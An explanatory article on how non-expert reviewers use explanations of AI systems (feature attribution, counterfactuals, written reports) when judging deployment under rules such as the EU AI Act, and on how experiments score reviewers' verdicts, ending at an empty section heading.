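# How non-expert reviewers use explanations of AI systems when judging deployment

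## What a deployment review asks and which explanations reviewers see

In a deployment review, regulators, auditors, procurement officers or panels of citizens judge whether an organisation may put an AI system into use, or advise on that judgement. Many of them are non-expert reviewers, who may know a great deal about law, medicine or accounts but have no specialist knowledge of machine learning, the technique most AI systems use to learn patterns from data. Developers therefore often supply explanations, which can be any account of why a system behaves as it does, from a heat map over an X-ray to a long written report.

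For example, a public employment office might have to decide whether to adopt a system for scoring job-seekers, as Austria's employment service once did. The system would use a client's age, schooling and work history to give a score from 0 to 100 for their chance of finding a job within six months. The office would treat any score below 50 as a forecast that the client will still be out of work after six months, and caseworkers would use these forecasts when assigning places on training courses.

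In a deployment review, the head of the office decides whether anybody may use the system at all. People easily confuse this with two other questions. A client who scores 30 wants to know whether that score is right. A caseworker with the client's file open wants to know whether to follow the system's advice, and the answer depends on the caseworker as well as the system. A forecast that is right 80% of the time helps someone who would be right 70% of the time alone, but may hurt someone who would be right 90% of the time.

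In an invented example, the system scores 1,000 people, 100 of whom are returning to work after years of caring for a relative. Its forecasts are wrong for 60 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. Overall it is right 85% of the time, so anyone who checks a handful of files will mostly find correct forecasts. For the returning carers it is right 40% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. The office could reasonably refuse the system for that reason, or allow it for everyone except returning carers, but it could not have discovered the problem from any single file.

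The head of the office must also consider things that no forecast contains. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, lists them for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 27*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a public body to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system. The body must describe how its staff will use the system, how often and for how long, whom the system is likely to affect and what harm it could cause them. It must also set out the human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The rule does not yet apply, and whether it would cover a job-seeker scorer depends on the system's intended purpose, but it gives a fair picture of what a deployment review involves. Most experiments on explanations ask participants about a single output or piece of advice, so applying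 their results to such reviews requires care.

### Who reviews, and what each reviewer can decide

In the EU, the first reviewer will usually be the developer. Developers assess their own systems, without an outside body, for every use on the AI Act's high-risk list except biometrics, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. Under the rule, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the developer verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks the design and development process.

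External auditors, called notified bodies in the Act, review a narrower set of systems and can grant or withhold a certificate. A developer of a biometric system may skip this review only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which create a legal presumption of compliance, or common specifications that the Commission can issue in their place. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard exists, on quality management, and that the rest are still in development. If the others are not ready in time and no common specifications replace them, an external auditor will have to examine each biometric system's quality management system and technical documentation under the European Commission's *Annex VII*. AI inside regulated products such as medical devices follows the procedure for that product, with the Act's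 requirements added.

Regulators, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities, mostly act once a system is on the market. They have the strongest power of anyone here because they can order a developer to change or withdraw a system. The employment office has less power but acts earlier, when it can decline to adopt a system. It must notify the regulator of the results of its rights assessment, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for permission. The same duty applies to private firms that provide public services, and the European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples.

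Within the office, a procurement officer decides whether to buy and on what terms, and can require the seller to hand over test results before anyone signs. Internal auditors report to the management that employs them. The EU AI Act does not require anyone to involve them. Damen, Wiersma and Aydin acknowledge this in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, a 2025 article from the consultancy Protiviti, but argue that the role is becoming essential. Banks are stricter about internal audits. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed data scientists at financial firms where every model had to pass an audit by risk and legal teams before use. Those teams wanted explanations to check whether a model was sound, and wanted to see whether small changes to an input produced unexpectedly large changes in the output.

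A citizen panel has whatever power its convener grants, which is typically the power to recommend.

### The kinds of explanation

The table applies seven kinds of explanation to the employment office. All the details are invented.

| Kind | Example | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Long unemployment took 15 points off this client's score, and age took off 10. | One output |
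| Concept-based explanation | Signs of a career break in a CV push scores down across the system. | The system's use of one concept |
| Similar training examples | The five past clients most like this one were all still out of work after six months. | One output |
| Counterfactual explanation | With a forklift licence, this client would have scored 55 instead of 30. | One output |
| Decision rule | Anyone over 50 who has been out of work for more than a year scores below 50. | A group of outputs, or all of them if the rules are complete |
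| Description of the data | The developer used the records of 200,000 clients from 2015 to 2019, and 4% of them were returning carers. | What the system learned from |
| Written report | A 40-page document gives the system's purpose, its accuracy for each group of clients and the tests it failed. | The whole system |

Written reports include safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

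Feature attribution was by far the most common kind of explanation among the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied. Its most common form was the Shapley value, which divides a total among the things that jointly produced it. Suppose a system uses only age and length of unemployment, and the average client scores 55. The system returns 50 given only this client's age, 45 given only the length of unemployment, and 30 given both. Age lowers the score by 5 points if it is added first and by 15 if it is added second, which averages to 10. Unemployment lowers it by 10 or 20, which averages to 15. The two averages add up to the 25 points that separate this client from the average one. With more features, the method averages over every possible order.

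Concept-based explanations start from an idea that a person can name. The researcher collects examples with and without the concept, finds how the model represents the difference, and measures how much changing that representation changes the output.

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would change the output. Finding one that could happen in real life is hard, and Bhatt and colleagues report that many tools instead return the nearest training case with the opposite result. The client and the reviewer may want different counterfactuals. A client can't act on "You would have passed if you were ten years younger", but a reviewer can learn from it that the system penalises age.

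A tool that explains a score with examples from its training data can show the past clients who most resemble the current client, or those whose records most influenced the score. The two kinds of example look alike on the page, but a close resemblance does not prove that a past client's record had any influence on the score.

The explanations that organisations deployed suited the client's question better than the reviewer's. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about thirty people at about twenty organisations on how they used explanations, and none reported deploying a method that explains a model as a whole. The interviews are weak evidence about current practice, because they date from 2020 or earlier and most of the organisations belonged to one non-profit network, the Partnership on AI. Explanations of single scores still pose a problem for reviewers, though. A reviewer can read fifty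 of them, but whoever picks the fifty clients strongly influences what the reviewer learns. If none of those clients is a returning carer, the reviewer won't see the fault in the invented case above.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility, which some researchers call alignment, is how well the explanation fits what the reader already believes. An explanation can have either without the other.

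Suppose one branch of the employment office closed partway through the period that the training data cover. Its records stop there, so its clients appear never to have found work, and the system learns to give lower scores to anyone with that branch's code. The code is a spurious signal, because it predicts the result in the training data but has no real connection to anyone's chances of finding work. Suppose also that two tools explain the same low score. One lists long unemployment and few qualifications, which any caseworker would find plausible. This explanation is unfaithful, because clients of that branch often had both and the tool attributes the score to them instead of to the branch code. The other tool lists the branch code. Its explanation is faithful but looks absurd, so a reviewer may well blame the tool for a fault in the model.

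Organisations have tended to favour explanations that seem plausible. Bhatt and colleagues found that they generally, if implicitly, judged whether an explanation was correct by comparing it with the views of domain experts, and that many thought a small gap between expert intuition and explanation was the key to success. Yet a gap can come from a bad explanation or from a bad model, and the interviewees knew that models pick up spurious signals. An organisation that closes the gap by choosing the explanation experts find more agreeable loses a warning that the model may be at fault. Engineers in the same study handled the gap better, treating a mismatch as a reason to investigate the model.

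The tests that organisations ran on their explanations offer limited protection against misleading ones. Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployments and the criterion each organisation used to compare explanation methods. In the three that served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, the criterion was completeness, the adding-up property from the Shapley example. Scores can add up to the right total and still assign points to the wrong features. Only one organisation tested for faithfulness, and its explanations went to engineers working on a smile detector.

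### What developers must show reviewers

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 to listed uses and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Parliament and Council signed on 8 July, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The lawmakers cited delays in standards and national authorities. A system already in use before the new dates is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If an employment office bought its scorer in December 2026, the Act's high-risk documentation duties would therefore not yet apply to the seller.

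Once the rules apply, developers will have to give different reviewers different information. Regulators and external auditors will get the technical documentation, which must present "in a clear and comprehensive form" the information they need to assess compliance. Small and mid-sized companies may fill in a simplified version, which auditors must accept.

The employment office gets instructions for use, which it must be able to understand. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what they must contain, including the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Two items that matter a great deal for a deployment review are conditional. Developers must give performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", and information that helps to explain or interpret outputs only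 "where applicable". A seller could thus report the 85% from the invented case, argue that a breakdown was not appropriate, and leave the office unaware of the carers. The article does not require any particular kind of explanation, such as feature attribution.

The European Commission's *Article 74* gives regulators full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their task requires. They can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. The Commission's AI Office can also order companies to explain the systems it supervises directly, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality authority,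 can obtain documents in accessible language through the regulator where their mandate requires it.

People affected by a high-risk system have a separate right to an explanation of its role in a decision about them. Damen and colleagues infer from this that the Act implicitly calls for explanation tools. They say such tools may or may not help a company comply, because some methods oversimplify a complex model and others give inconsistent explanations of it.

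In *What goes into an explanation?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, names auditors and external reviewers as one of the audiences an organisation should keep in mind, and notes that each audience may need a different level of detail. The ICO separates outcome-based explanations, which cover a particular decision, from process-based ones, which cover how an organisation designed and runs the system. It describes six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. A reviewer at the employment office would draw mostly on the process-based ones. For data, these cover where the training records came from, who chose them, how the team checked their quality, and what it did to make them representative. A question about returning carers or a closed branch could come up here. The ICO presents these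 as things an organisation "may need to show", and describes the primary aim of explaining AI decisions as justifying a particular result to the person it affects.

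## How researchers score a reviewer's judgement

In a real deployment review, nobody may ever learn whether the verdict was right. If the employment office rejects the scorer, the scorer never runs there, and if the office adopts it, a fault like the one affecting returning carers could take years to be noticed. Researchers who want to know whether explanations lead to better verdicts therefore use systems whose faults they already know, usually because they added them.

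### Where the right answer comes from

The common method is to plant a defect. A researcher puts a spurious signal, such as the closed branch's code, into a model's training data, then asks participants about the model. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used pictures of two made-up animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs sits inwards or outwards. When the leg position was ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour could help the model tell them apart. The shape of the animals' blocks also correlated with the type of animal, but it added no information beyond the leg position. Background colour was unrelated to the type of animal.

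A model may not learn a fault in its data, so Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time and counted how often the model's answer flipped. It flipped in 41.7% of cases for the legs, 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for background. Because the last two figures are close, the team also compared the direction of the changes in output. Changing the block shape tended to push the output one way, while changing the background pushed it at random. So even when researchers plant a defect themselves, the answers they count as correct depend partly on which test they trust.

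Researchers can also construct the case themselves, without a model. For *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues showed people 24 photographs of meals with known fat content and wrote the AI's answers themselves, making six of them wrong. For a deployment review, a researcher could write a test report in which a system falls below a stated minimum accuracy, so that the minimum determines the right verdict. This gives researchers full control over the case, but participants never see the mistakes that a real system makes. About a third of the 22 experiments on AI advice that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used simulated systems.

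People who know that a system has a fault may still disagree about whether to reject it. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. To mark those answers wrong, a researcher must assume that a bias of that size makes a model unfit, and a participant could reasonably disagree. In the main study, the team asked which attributes were relevant to the model. Those answers can be checked, but they don't show whether a participant would approve the model for deployment.

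### Why one group sees no explanation

People can often spot a fault just by looking at what a model does. In the main study by Sixt and colleagues, online participants with academic degrees judged which of five attributes the model used. Those who saw counterfactual explanations were right 84.5% of the time, and those who saw only a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by the model's output, were right 80.8% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. Without the second group, the researchers might have credited the explanations for what participants could learn from the pictures alone.

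Many studies lack such a group. *Two4Two* (2021), an earlier paper on the same pictures, gives the example of the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, a widely used feature-attribution tool.

The comparison group should receive everything the explanation group receives except the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues had one group with no AI and another that saw the AI's recommendations without explanations. Only a comparison with the second group isolates the effect of the explanation, because a comparison with the first would also include the effect of the recommendation. In a deployment review, the equivalent is to give every reviewer the same test results and sample outputs, and to give a random half of them explanations as well.

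### Scoring the verdicts

In a hypothetical example, two groups of reviewers judge 100 systems, 20 of which are defective. Only one group receives explanations of the systems.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Defective systems rejected, of 20 | 10 | 9 |
| Sound systems rejected, of 80 | 8 | 4 |
| Detection rate, H | 50% | 45% |
| False-rejection rate, F | 10% | 5% |
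| Accuracy | 82% | 85% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.28 | 1.52 |
| False approvals | 10 | 11 |
| Total cost | 108 | 114 |
| Mean stated confidence | 75% | 90% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | −7 | +5 |

The detection rate H is the share of defective systems that reviewers reject, and the false-rejection rate F is the share of sound systems that they reject. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. It rises by three points here because, per 100 verdicts, the explanations prevent four false rejections and add one false approval. Accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight. With four sound systems for every defective one, a reviewer who approved every system without examining any would score 80%.

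An experiment needs to measure both the hit rate (H), which is the share of defective models a participant rejects, and the false-alarm rate (F), which is the share of sound models they reject. If every model in a study is defective, a participant who rejects everything gets a perfect score, and the researcher cannot tell whether they recognised the defects or were suspicious of every model. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper on testing how well people work with AI, that a test rewards suspicion if it scores only the errors people catch.

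Sensitivity combines the two rates in one number, d′ = z(H) − z(F). The function z turns a share into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. The formula comes from signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to people who watch for inaccurate and unfair outputs. In this theory, each system gives the reviewer some evidence that it is faulty, defective systems give more on average, and the reviewer rejects any system whose evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines d′ as the distance between the two distributions of evidence in units of their spread. When d′ is zero, the reviewer can't tell defective systems from sound ones.

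The explanations help on this measure, raising d′ from 1.28 to 1.52. The rise depends on assuming bell curves, though. The difference between H and F is 40 points in both groups, so if half of the systems were defective and the two rates stayed the same, accuracy would be 70% with or without explanations. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses another index, A′, for explanations of recommender systems. A′ runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, and here it rises only from 0.81 to 0.83. A researcher who reports a gain in d′ should also report H and F.

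In addition, z has no finite value at rates of 0% or 100%, which are common in small experiments. Researchers often correct for this by adding 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total before calculating the rates.

### Counting the cost of each error

If a false approval costs 10 units and a false rejection costs 1, the group without explanations runs up a cost of 10 × 10 + 8 × 1 = 108, and the group with them 11 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 114. The expected cost per system is

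p × (1 − H) × (cost of a false approval) + (1 − p) × F × (cost of a false rejection),

where p is the share of systems that are defective. It rises from 1.08 to 1.14.

The result depends heavily on the assumed error costs and the share of systems that are defective. If a false approval cost less than four times as much as a false rejection, the explanations would lower the total cost. They would also lower it at the original error costs if fewer than about 9% of the systems were defective. An experiment that plants a defect in half of its models therefore can't show directly how explanations would affect the total cost for an office that rarely reviews a defective one. The researcher would have to recalculate the cost with the office's own figures and assume that reviewers keep the same H and F when defects are rare.

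With these penalties, both groups also approve far too many systems. Rejecting all 100 would incur a total penalty of only 80. According to Peh and colleagues, when correct verdicts earn nothing, the best threshold is the ratio of sound to defective systems, multiplied by the penalty for a false rejection and divided by the penalty for a false approval. Here that is 4 × 1/10, or 0.4. A reviewer should therefore reject a system when the evidence is at least 0.4 times as likely to come from a defective system as from a sound one, which means rejecting many systems that are probably sound.

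The threshold reviewers actually used can be calculated from H and F. If the two bell curves have the same spread, it is e raised to the power (z(F)² − z(H)²)/2, which gives 2.3 without explanations and 3.8 with them. If both groups had used a threshold of 0.4, reviewers without explanations would have approved 1.8 defective systems on average and rejected 42 sound ones, for a loss of about 60. Reviewers with explanations would have approved 1.7 defective systems and rejected 35 sound ones, for a loss of about 52. The explanations therefore carried information that could have reduced the loss, but reviewers did not get this benefit because they became more willing to approve. Better explanations would not fix that, but telling reviewers how much each kind of error matters might.

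One extra false approval in 20 could easily be chance. A researcher needs roughly 1,600 independent verdicts on defective systems in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a detection rate of 45% from one of 50%. Verdicts from one reviewer are rarely independent, because someone who has just caught a bad system may look harder at the next. *Evaluating Prediction-Based Interventions with Human Decision Makers in Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) shows a related problem with predictive aids. Under several models of how decision makers use such an aid, their decisions about different people depend on one another, which breaks assumptions behind the usual estimates of the aid's effect.

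### Confidence and changes of mind

Overconfidence is mean stated confidence minus accuracy. In the example, reviewers without explanations say they are 75% sure on average and are right 82% of the time, so they are 7 points underconfident. Reviewers with explanations say they are 90% sure and are right 85% of the time, so they are 5 points overconfident. Confidence is 15 points higher with explanations, but accuracy is only 3 points higher. This matters because an office head who feels 90% sure is less likely to ask the seller for another test.

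Subtracting accuracy from confidence works only if participants give their confidence as a probability. Ratings from 1 to 5 can show that explanations made people more confident, but not that they became overconfident, because "4 out of 5" doesn't correspond to a particular level of accuracy. Participants paid a flat fee also have no financial reason to report their confidence honestly. Under a proper scoring rule, their expected payment is highest when they state what they really believe. One such rule deducts the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so a reviewer who says 90% loses 0.01 units if right and 0.81 if wrong.

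To measure changes of mind, researchers ask for a verdict before the explanation and again after it. The rate of decision change is the share of verdicts that differ. Suppose the two columns of the table came from the same reviewers, before and after. The total number of right verdicts rises by three, but many more verdicts could have changed:

| Change after the explanation | Number of verdicts |
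|---|---|
| Defective system: approval becomes rejection | 3 |
| Defective system: rejection becomes approval | 4 |
| Sound system: rejection becomes approval | 6 |
| Sound system: approval becomes rejection | 2 |

Reviewers changed 15 of their 100 verdicts, nine for the better and six for the worse. The 15% rate alone doesn't separate improvements from mistakes, so it helps to report how many of the 18 initially wrong verdicts were corrected (nine, or half) and how many of the 82 initially right verdicts stayed right (76, or 93%).

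Experiments on AI advice use similar measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switches to the AI's answer. This doesn't show whether the participant was right to switch, so newer studies also report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often participants switched when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Raees and Papangelis found the first measure in 10 of their 22 studies and the second in nine. Neither applies directly to a deployment review, because an explanation of how a system works usually contains no recommendation to approve or reject it. Most participants also had little connection to such reviews, since 20 of the 22 studies used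 lay participants or crowd workers.

### What ratings and self-reported trust miss

Many experiments ask participants how much they trust a system, how useful they found an explanation, or which of two explanations they prefer. High trust is appropriate only if the system is sound, so an average trust rating across participants can't show whether an explanation worked. Raees and Papangelis also point out that people can express high trust in a system simply because its answers match their own.

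Buçinca and colleagues tested directly whether ratings predict performance. Participants used a simulated AI to help them decide whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given level. For half of the meals, the AI's explanation showed four similar meals, and for the other half it listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. People trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they caught the AI's mistakes better with the similar meals. A developer who chose the explanation by asking users would have picked the one that left more mistakes unnoticed. The participants were online workers judging single outputs in a low-stakes task, so the result is a reason for caution about ratings but doesn't show which format suits a regulator.

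The same team ran a version in which 183 people had to predict the AI's answer from the explanation instead of judging the meal. Participants trusted and preferred the similar meals, the reverse of the result in the real task. Predicting a model's output forces people to study the explanation, which they may not do when they are focused on their own decision. Tests of whether people understand an explanation therefore can't replace tests of whether they decide well with it.

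Self-reported confidence can be similarly unreliable. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants who were more confident in their performance tended to perform worse.

### Measuring information per second

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, proposed a single score that combines accuracy with speed. Their information transfer rate is

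ITR = I / t,

where t is the average time per answer in seconds and I is the mutual information between a person's answers and a reference, in bits. Mutual information measures how much one set of labels reveals about another. It is zero if the labels are unrelated, and one bit if they match perfectly on a question with two equally common answers.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, sorted book descriptions into nine categories or marked film reviews as positive or negative. Some saw plain text, and others saw three highlighted words chosen either by LIME or by COVAR, a simpler method that picks words whose presence correlates with the model's predictions. No workers saw the predictions. With COVAR highlights, the rate measured against the true labels rose by 19% for books, from 0.165 to 0.197 bits per second, and by 113% for film reviews, from 0.028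 to 0.060.

Schmidt and Biessmann call the workers "auditors" and conclude that explanations can more than double their productivity in an audit task. However, the workers labelled texts without knowing a model was involved, and none of them judged the model or approved a system.

The 113% gain also sounds larger than the underlying change. Accuracy on film reviews rose from 78.0% to 84.5%, and the average time fell from 8.9 to 6.7 seconds. Multiplying each rate, in bits per second, by its average time gives about 0.25 bits per review without highlights and 0.40 with them. That is a gain of about 60%, and the rest of the 113% comes from faster answers. Saving two seconds per review matters to a firm that labels millions of them, but hardly at all to an office deciding once whether to buy a scorer.

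Mutual information is also a poor measure of a verdict because it doesn't distinguish correct answers from reversed ones. A reviewer who approved every defective system and rejected every sound one would score as highly as a perfect reviewer. It also ignores how serious each kind of error is.

Schmidt and Biessmann calculate a trust coefficient by dividing the rate measured against the model's predictions by the rate measured against the true labels. A value above 1 means that people's answers carry more information about the model's predictions than about the true labels. For film reviews, the coefficient was 0.713 without highlights, 0.961 with LIME and 1.215 with COVAR. COVAR's highlights helped most with accuracy, but they also drew people towards the model's mistakes.

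### When researchers can call a participant wrong

All of these scores compare verdicts with an answer key. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that a mismatch with the key does not by itself show that someone decided badly. Someone who takes an umbrella after a forecast of likely rain has decided well even if the day stays dry. Researchers should score whether a choice was the best one given what the person knew. They can do this only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best choice from the materials the participant was given.

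For researchers to score their judgement, participants must know which verdicts they can give, what might be true of the system, and the scoring rule, which sets what each verdict gains or loses in each case. They must also know how common defects are and how the evidence relates to defects, unless the evidence itself states the probability of a defect.

The worked example shows what goes wrong when researchers don't tell reviewers the costs of errors. If the researcher tells reviewers only that one system in five is defective and that they should be as accurate as possible, the best threshold is 4. The reviewers with explanations used a threshold of 3.8, so they chose almost perfectly. If the researcher later decides that a false approval costs ten times as much as a false rejection, the best threshold becomes 0.4 and the same verdicts look reckless. But the reviewers didn't make an error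 of judgement by failing to guess costs they were never told.

When the problem is fully specified, researchers can investigate why people fall short. Hullman and colleagues separate four sources of loss. A reviewer may start with the wrong idea of how common defects are, misread the explanation, read it correctly but change their beliefs too little, or reach the right belief and still choose the wrong verdict. In pilots by Sixt and colleagues, people passed a model that they knew was biased. They might have made the last mistake, or they might equally have thought the bias too small to matter. Researchers cannot tell which happened unless the study states how bad each wrong verdict would be.

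Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. The standard applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. A draft of the paper, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), lists each study. The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues fell short of the standard and paid a flat fee. At least 14 of the 39 paid participants the same regardless of their answers, and 25 analysed answers under a different scoring rule from the one that set the pay.

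The critique applies most strongly to findings that people rely on AI too much or too little. Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which participants decide whether to book flights with help from a model that predicts delays. Participants who also see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. But the researchers never tell participants how often flights are late, and the model's confidence figure doesn't give the chance of a delay, so participants cannot work out when following the model is a mistake. Studies in which participants judge whether to deploy a system have the same weakness if they don't specify a minimum standard or how serious each kind of error would be.

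Randomised comparisons remain valid despite this critique. If reviewers with explanations reject fewer defective systems than reviewers without them, the explanations caused the difference, whatever the participants knew about costs. The researcher can report that effect, but can't conclude that either group was irrational. Likewise, the meal experiment can still show that people caught more errors with one format than with the other. The critique doesn't apply to studies that only describe how people perceive a system.

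Some researchers deliberately leave the problem vague, hoping that participants will behave as they would at work. Hullman and colleagues reply that people in an experiment don't have the goals they would have in the real setting, so a vague problem leaves them to make different guesses about what the researcher wants. That reply is convincing for crowd workers who have never bought a scorer, but less so for a working regulator or procurement officer, who may know the consequences of a false approval better than the researcher does. Hullman and colleagues allow for such knowledge if the experiment measures it, for example by asking for a judgement before showing any AI output. An experiment could similarly ask professionals, before they see an explanation, how common they think defects are and how much worse a false approval would be than a false rejection. It could then score each verdict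 against those answers.

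## Whether explanations help reviewers reject a defective model

### The wolf classifier that relied on snow

A small demonstration with photographs of wolves and huskies did much to raise hopes that explanations can expose a bad model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

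The team then showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were right, but the classifier had taken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations of the ten answers. LIME divides a photograph into patches, hides different combinations of them, and scores each patch by fitting a simple formula to the changes in the classifier's output.

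Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. If withholding trust counts as rejection, the share of students who rejected the classifier rose from 63% to 89%.

However, the design favoured the explanations. All the students had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, because the team thought the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations. None of them judged a sound classifier, so LIME might have made them suspicious of a sound one too. The experiment also had no comparison group, and being asked the same question twice may itself make people reconsider.

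Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people without machine learning expertise, on a question closer to a deployment review. Workers on Mechanical Turk chose which of two classifiers would better distinguish texts about Christianity from texts about atheism in the real world. One was trained on raw newsgroup posts, including headers and authors' names that predict the topic in that collection but not elsewhere. For the other, the team had removed many of those clues. The raw version scored higher on held-out posts from the same collection (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on religious web pages from other sources (57.3% against 69.0%), so choosing by test accuracy would have meant picking the wrong one.

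The workers saw explanations of up to six words each for six documents, and most of them picked the better classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that even non-experts can identify such irregularities when they have explanations. But this experiment also had no group without explanations. Comparing two classifiers is also easier than judging one, because the sensible words in one list make the odd words in the other stand out. The head of the employment office will often have only one scorer to judge.

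A larger experiment has since confirmed part of the wolf result. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) built a similar classifier and recruited 242 Mechanical Turk workers, about 30 for each of eight groups. The workers studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones shown without explanations, and did this three times. The classifier was wrong on half of the photographs, so knowing a wolf from a husky didn't help workers predict its answers.

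In the last round, workers who had studied only the photographs predicted the classifier's answer 62.9% of the time. Workers who had also seen heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM predicted it 84.1% of the time. Another group saw heat maps unrelated to the classifier and scored 61.4%, so the gain came from the content of the maps rather than from people paying more attention to a picture with a map beside it.

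The same methods made no significant difference when a stronger classifier had to tell kit foxes from red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a heat map shows where the important part of a picture is, but not what about it matters. If the map highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responded to its shape or its length. Snow is an easier case, because anyone who sees the map highlight the ground beside the wolf can guess that the model is responding to the snow. Colin and colleagues measured only whether people understood the model, and did not ask whether anyone would approve it.

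### Testers who could put a classifier on sale

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They were recruited through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. The testers saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's label and a heat map for each. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

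The heat maps came from three feature-attribution methods. Gradient measures how much a small change in each pixel changes the output. SmoothGrad averages that measure over many noisy copies of the photograph, and Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a blank image to the photograph.

One of the planted defects was a spurious signal. In the training photographs for that model, every breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and blue sky for Chihuahuas. Another model learned from photographs whose breed labels the team had randomised. The median ratings were:

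| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Learned from wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Testers did not need a heat map to recognize that the model trained on random labels was defective. With ten breeds, such a model should get only about one photograph in ten right, and anyone who knows the breeds will notice the errors. Most testers said they rejected it because its predictions were wrong. For the same reason, they also rejected a model whose final layer the team had scrambled and a sound model that the team applied to breeds it had never learned.

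Testers had no such clue with the background model, because the team tested it on photographs with the same backgrounds as in training, where the shortcut still works. They had to rely on the heat maps. For each of the three methods, most testers said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people fail to identify defective models from feature attributions and rely mainly on predictions. The ratings for the defective background model are a little more encouraging than this conclusion suggests. With SmoothGrad, testers gave the sound model a mean rating of 3.77 and the background model 1.98. With Gradient, the means were 3.88 and 2.35. With Integrated Gradients, however, testers rated the background model slightly higher than the sound one, at 3.05 against 2.81.

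It is hard to say how much the good maps contributed, because no group rated the models without them. The photographs also differed between the two models. Those for the background model showed dogs on substituted scenery, and some testers may have marked the model down because the pictures looked odd. (The paper also gives a mean of 1.31 for SmoothGrad on the model with wrong labels, which is impossible if the median was 2, but either figure is a clear rejection.)

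### What happened when researchers warned reviewers

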